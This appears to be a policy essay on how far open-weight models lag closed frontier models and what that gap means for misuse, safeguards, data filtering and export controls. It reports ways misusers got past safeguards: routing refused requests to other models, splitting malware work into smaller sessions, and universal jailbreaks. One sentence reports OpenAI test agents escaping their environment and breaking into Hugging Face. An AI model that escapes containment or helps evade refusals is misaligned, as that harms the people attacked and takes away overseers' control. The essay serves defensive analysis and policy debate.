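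Refusals can also lead people to use other models. One platform gave virologists covert access to Claude, and its developers added a feature that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and began sending biology requests to more permissive models.

Other operators divide the work between models by difficulty. A Chinese company behind a network of deceptive dating apps had Claude play more than 4,700 fake people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company also employed real people to make the apps seem genuine. It gave these workers short suggested replies from a small, weaker model by another developer, which was good enough for the task.

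### What the record misses

Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't trace misuse of a downloaded model. Such misuse becomes visible only when it leaves evidence elsewhere, such as malware that names its model or a hosting company's records. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write malware or scam emails may leave no such evidence.

A count of known cases can't show that attackers rarely use open-weight models, because nobody knows what share of attackers using each kind of model is detected. Suppose 1,000 attackers use closed models and another 1,000 use open-weight ones, and investigators discover 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. Closed models would account for 200 of the 210 known cases, or about 95%, even though both kinds were equally popular.

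Investigators who find an attack often can't tell which model helped. Google concluded that criminals had used AI to build the exploit it discovered in 2026, partly because the code was written in a textbook style and included an invented severity score. It couldn't identify the model, but said it probably wasn't Gemini. Microsoft described part of the suspected Russian spies' operation in July 2026, and Anthropic could later explain how they had used AI because it had their requests to Claude. If they had used a downloaded model, investigators probably wouldn't know how AI had helped them.

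Users may not know which model they are using either. One criminal group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing the reverse by passing almost 300,000 requests from Kimi customers to Claude in ten days. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was doing surveillance work. An investigator who knew only which service this customer had signed up for would have counted the case as misuse of Kimi.

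Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable or new and says they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Google's researchers also investigate attacks that don't involve Google's models, so they see a slightly wider range of attacks. According to SecurityBrief Asia, they reported in September 2026 that attackers were using both commercial and open-weight models for vulnerability research, exploit prototypes and malware.

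### Reasons to choose each kind

Closed models are more capable, need no special hardware and come with convenient tools. About 80% of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude Code, a ready-made scaffold for programming.

Open-weight models offer privacy and freedom from bans and refusals, but many attackers have so far managed without these advantages. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and detection. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller sessions.

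Better safeguards on closed models would probably lead more attackers to use open-weight models. Closed developers might then detect fewer cases, but their reports wouldn't show whether attackers had given up or moved to models that nobody monitors.

Hardware costs are less of an obstacle for skilled attackers than for ordinary users. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes hackers linked to China who use their victims' computing power, which also reduces outside monitoring. Such hackers might be able to run a large open-weight model without owning or renting a data centre.

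### Which attackers the gap affects

Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Skill and knowledge affect how much of the work the model has to do, while money and infrastructure affect which open-weight models an attacker can run. An attacker who can wait six months may be able to download a model as good as today's closed ones.

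Unskilled individuals depend most on the model. A July 2026 commentary in Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let Claude supply most of the expertise. The author argues that a locally run Qwen 3.6 could now do the same, and that everyday hacking no longer requires a frontier model. That is plausible for poorly protected targets, but vague instructions leave more of the planning to the model, and Provos found that a small Qwen model couldn't manage his workflow for finding software flaws. The gap between small and frontier models could therefore stop a beginner who has only a home computer, at least until small models improve.

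Low skill is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk and found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

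For fraudsters and propagandists, the gap probably matters very little, because small open-weight models already write good short messages. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found people making with Claude drew little or no genuine engagement, and the operations that reached the most people used established state media. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found no breakthrough from AI in influence operations.

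Organised criminals can rent or steal computing power, and they can choose easy targets. They don't need a frontier model to use stolen passwords or attack unpatched devices. A better model matters more if they want to attack well-defended companies or find new flaws, because they may not have people who can do that work. The gap probably matters most to groups like these, which can use an exploit but lack the skill to create one.

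States have the most to gain from the privacy of open-weight models and can afford to run the largest ones. Several state-linked groups used Claude anyway, which suggests they valued its ability or convenience more than secrecy. A frontier model could help states work faster and attack more targets, but those with weaker hacking teams have more to gain from it, since strong teams can often succeed without one.

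There is no comparable record for terrorism. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, still treats a major AI-enabled attack as a future possibility and relies on hypothetical scenarios. For a biological attack, the gap would probably matter most to a group with one or two trained members, since novices lack the laboratory skill to use better advice.

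## How much protection the gap gives

Safeguards on a closed model can only stop misuse that the best unguarded model doesn't already make possible. Suppose a frontier model without safeguards would succeed at some harmful task 80% of the time, and the best open-weight model without refusals would succeed 50% of the time. Perfect safeguards on the frontier model then lower a misuser's success rate by only 30 percentage points if the misuser can run the open-weight model. If a jailbreak lets the misuser succeed 65% of the time with the frontier model, the safeguards lower the rate by only 15 points.

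The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which get past safeguards on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that misusers may also combine a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them.

Even if a closed model's safeguards were perfect, they would stop mattering for this task once an open-weight model also succeeded 80% of the time. Closed developers would probably have a stronger model by then, with safeguards restricting access to its newer abilities. So safeguards may always keep some abilities out of reach, but they only delay access to any particular one.

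### The abilities of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and GPT-5.5 followed the same month. AISI counts their improvement in hacking among the largest it has seen. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by 4 to 7 months. If so, open-weight models should have reached the same level between August 7 and November 7.

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for this jump, because the open-weight models it had tested matched only closed models from before April. The table shows when the weights of comparable models came out.

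| Ability | Open-weight model | Weights available | Time since April 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3 | by July 27 | under 4 months |
| Scoring about 55% on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | about two weeks after its August launch | 4 to 5 months |
| Matching Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4 | just under 7 months |

Kimi K3 arrived 11 days before the window opened, though its single success doesn't show that it was as reliable as Mythos Preview.

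The two scores are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.3's 54.4% comes from Z.ai's own tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Mythos Preview's 57.2% comes from CAISI's. The last row assumes that Mythos Preview would have done as well as Mythos 5 on those ranges. If it would have done worse, the delay was about five months.

The estimate held up fairly well, even across an unusually large jump, but it applies only to hacking. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. With a 12-month lag, open-weight models would not reach the April 2026 frontier until April 2027.

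OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardest range, was available by late October, when Moonshot compared its own model with Astra. If the same lag holds, open-weight models would reach that level between late February and late May 2027, or sooner if the lag is counted from Astra's actual release.

### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time". While it lasts, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

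The delay helps most if defenders start work before it ends. Let L be the lag, and let T be the time defenders need to find the flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. If they start as soon as the closed model appears, they are exposed for

T − L months, or not at all if T is less than L

If open-weight models lag the frontier by five months and defenders need six months to prepare, defenders who start when the frontier model comes out are exposed for one month. If they wait until the open-weight model comes out, they are exposed for all six, and the lag has postponed the attacks without preventing them.

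Finding flaws is now the quickest part of securing software. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Someone still has to fix them all, and a fix protects only the people who install it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers before people install it. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox's security fixes into working exploits.

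Some defenders also get less time than the full lag. The roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic first admitted to Project Glasswing had 111 days with Mythos Preview before the deadline for Kimi K3's weights. The 150 or so added in June had at most 55 days. Everyone else had to rely on the companies that make their software. Fable 5 came out for the public on June 9, but its classifiers blocked hacking tasks for defenders as well as attackers.

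Organisations without special access can still follow the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, repeated by AISI, to invest in basic security and use AI for defence. Basic security doesn't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use, so it can keep working after the delay is over. Strong security kept Kimi K3.1 Pro out of AISI's hardest range but didn't stop GPT-6 Astra, so the same defences may not be enough when open-weight models reach Astra's level.

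### Where a delay matters

A delay protects people from harms that require more ability than unguarded models have. In July, for example, the best closed models could often write an exploit to take over a browser, but Kimi K3 couldn't, so anyone relying on open-weight models for that kind of attack had to wait for a better one.

The gap no longer gives much protection against phishing and propaganda, because small open-weight models already write good short messages. Safeguards on a frontier model may still matter for harder parts of a scam, such as building a convincing website.

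Since July, an open-weight model has been able to break into a simulated company network with weak defenses. A better closed model would succeed more often, so its safeguards still have some value, but such an attack is now possible without bypassing them.

The protection is harder to judge in biology because nobody knows how much ability a misuser would need, or whether a lack of laboratory skill would stop most of them anyway. If misuse requires a threshold level of ability, a short delay in reaching it does little by itself. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% each month once that ability is available without safeguards. Over five years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. If the ability becomes available five months later, the chance over the same five years is 42%. If defenders also use those five months to halve the monthly risk, it falls to 24%.

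These figures are invented, but the difference between them explains why proposals for biology focus on defences outside the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, for example, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works no matter which model a person has used. But introducing it in many countries could easily take longer than four months, SecureBio's estimate of the lag in biology.

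### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Developers of open-weight models can themselves try to make the published model less dangerous. The best-documented attempt is Moonshot's. The company noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, according to Maier. For the version it published, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

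Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to run its own code on the target. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the published version.

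The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 scored 33%. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.5 points more than K3, and the removal cancelled about a sixth of that gain.

An attacker could make up the difference with more attempts. If each attempt were independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks within three attempts would solve about 89% within four and 94% within five. These figures probably overstate the attacker's success, because attempts aren't fully independent: some tasks may be beyond the model however often it tries.

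Removing the security data may have had little effect because hacking and ordinary programming require much the same skills. A model that learns to understand and repair complicated software also learns a lot about how to break it. Moonshot may also have removed the data too late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The first explanation seems to account for more of the result, because the score rose from 33% to 81% during training that left the security data out.

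Apparently no one has published a test of how much of the lost ability further training would restore. Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison because the company hasn't published the version trained with the data. AISI's December tests left out exploit development, the ability Moonshot had tried to reduce.

It is still unusual for a developer to publish such a comparison at all, and it gives other developers a figure to beat.

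### Other ways to protect open-weight models

**Holding back the weights.** Z.ai waited about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best hacking models and haven't said when that requirement will end. Two weeks adds about 8% to a lag of five and a half months. The security partners who test the model can use that time to fix flaws it finds, but few of their customers will have installed the fixes before anyone can download the weights. A longer wait would help more, but an open-weight developer would lose users because a rival may publish something better within weeks.

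Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release. Tse and colleagues say it should last because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. In the studies they cite, filtering also didn't make models worse at unrelated tasks.

Even where filtering works, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to leave out. The evidence that filtering works is best for biology, where dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering will do less against hacking, unless starting earlier makes a large difference.

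**Tamper-resistant training** aims to make safeguards so hard to remove that an attacker would have to come close to retraining the whole model. So far the results are poor. Tse and colleagues report that attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it instead of removing it, and that a small amount of further training has broken even the best methods. They also report that the usual tests can make these defences look stronger than they are. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on the approach and want developers to invest more in it. They may be right, but the approach is not yet reliable enough to count on for a model being released now.

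The cost of hardware keeps Kimi K3 out of most homes, but companies can still run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each, which would fill about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for example, describes tests on a copy that Irregular ran itself.

The hardware barrier also shrinks as smaller models improve. GLM-5.3, which came out about a month after Kimi K3, has 753 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3. It tied with Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index and did much better on ExploitBench. By the same calculation, its weights would fit on about 12 graphics cards.

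Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3's weights, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports. The licence may influence hosting companies and other businesses because courts can enforce it against them, but a criminal who downloads the weights can ignore it.

### Whether developers should publish such models

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. His main reason is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

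In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, cites this experience and says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos considers that claim overstated.

Both arguments have some merit because they concern different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an emergency, but most hospitals don't. Users of an open-weight model also don't need a company's approval, and no classifier will cut them off during an investigation because their questions look like an attacker's. Delangue's example only partly shows this advantage. Moonshot makes a related point about teams that check old software that rarely gets a security review.

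The case for publishing a model's weights depends mostly on whether defenders could get the same help from a closed model. If every serious defender had access to Mythos 5 or something better, publishing the weights of a weaker model would mainly benefit attackers. At the moment Anthropic and OpenAI decide who counts as a serious defender, and many organisations outside rich countries will probably find it hard to qualify. Giving vetted access to more defenders would therefore weaken the case for publishing the most dangerous models, and closed developers could do it quickly.

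OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed with Papadatos when GLM-5.3 came out, warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to give this warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 had done so poorly at the most serious exploits. That argument was reasonable in August, but GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits have since weakened it.

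### Bans and export controls

An American ban on publishing weights would leave most of the problem in place. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and people everywhere could keep downloading them. Hedlin argues that the United States should instead build safer open-weight models of its own. He thinks this would also make an agreement with China easier, since both countries would be accepting limits on something they produce.

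He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, and that its agencies favour such models when they buy AI. The safety standard is the weak point, because it would have to require protections that still work after the weights are published, and data filtering is the only one anyone has shown to do so.

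Hedlin also proposes that closed developers sell open-weight developers the right to train on their models' answers. This would help American companies compete, but it could shorten the lag between open-weight and frontier models. If the answers included security work, open-weight models would learn those skills directly from frontier models, and defenders would have less time to prepare. Excluding those answers would avoid some of this, although Moonshot's experience suggests that models gain much of the same ability from ordinary programming data.

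The US government used export controls on closed models in June 2026, when an order led Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can also work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

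The case for controls is strongest before a model's weights are published. A government can stop a company in its own country from releasing a model, and it can restrict sales of the chips that developers need to train the next one. Chip controls work slowly, but they might make future open-weight models lag further behind the frontier. Neither step affects copies that people already have, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

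Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk left out open-weight models in mid-2026. China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while calling for human control over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. So developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a dangerous model.

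### Risks that rivals' models already pose

Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with models already available. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and concluded that publishing it would add little to the existing danger. Özcan and colleagues object that such a comparison is "based on a moving target" and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

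Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push the absolute limit of hacking ability forward, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's range results fit the second claim poorly, since they put Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with Mythos 5, whose public version was more than four months old when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

Even if Moonshot keeps to its rule, the rule sets no upper limit on capability. Each time OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the level Moonshot allows itself rises three months later. If every open-weight developer followed a rule like this, it could guarantee defenders some time to prepare, but less than the 4 to 7 months they have had anyway. The delay would also be three months however dangerous the ability is, which may not always be enough.

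Tse and colleagues combine both kinds of judgement. They recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open-weight model that exceeds the closed frontier, standard testing for one that equals it, and lighter checks for one well below it. They also want developers to treat an ability as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can withdraw it. Under their approach, whether a release is acceptable depends partly on how well society could cope with the misuse, so a model that adds nothing new could still be too dangerous to publish if defences are poor.

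This is a sensible correction, but it is hard to apply when a rival has already released an equally capable model. Withholding a second model then protects almost nobody, and the first developer's decision effectively sets the standard for everyone.

Once an open-weight model can do a task as well as Mythos 5, blocking requests for that task on Mythos 5 inconveniences legitimate users and stops few determined attackers. A developer could then reasonably relax such safeguards on its older models, but it would first need to check that the open-weight model is as good at the particular task. Nobody has yet published that comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 for exploit development.
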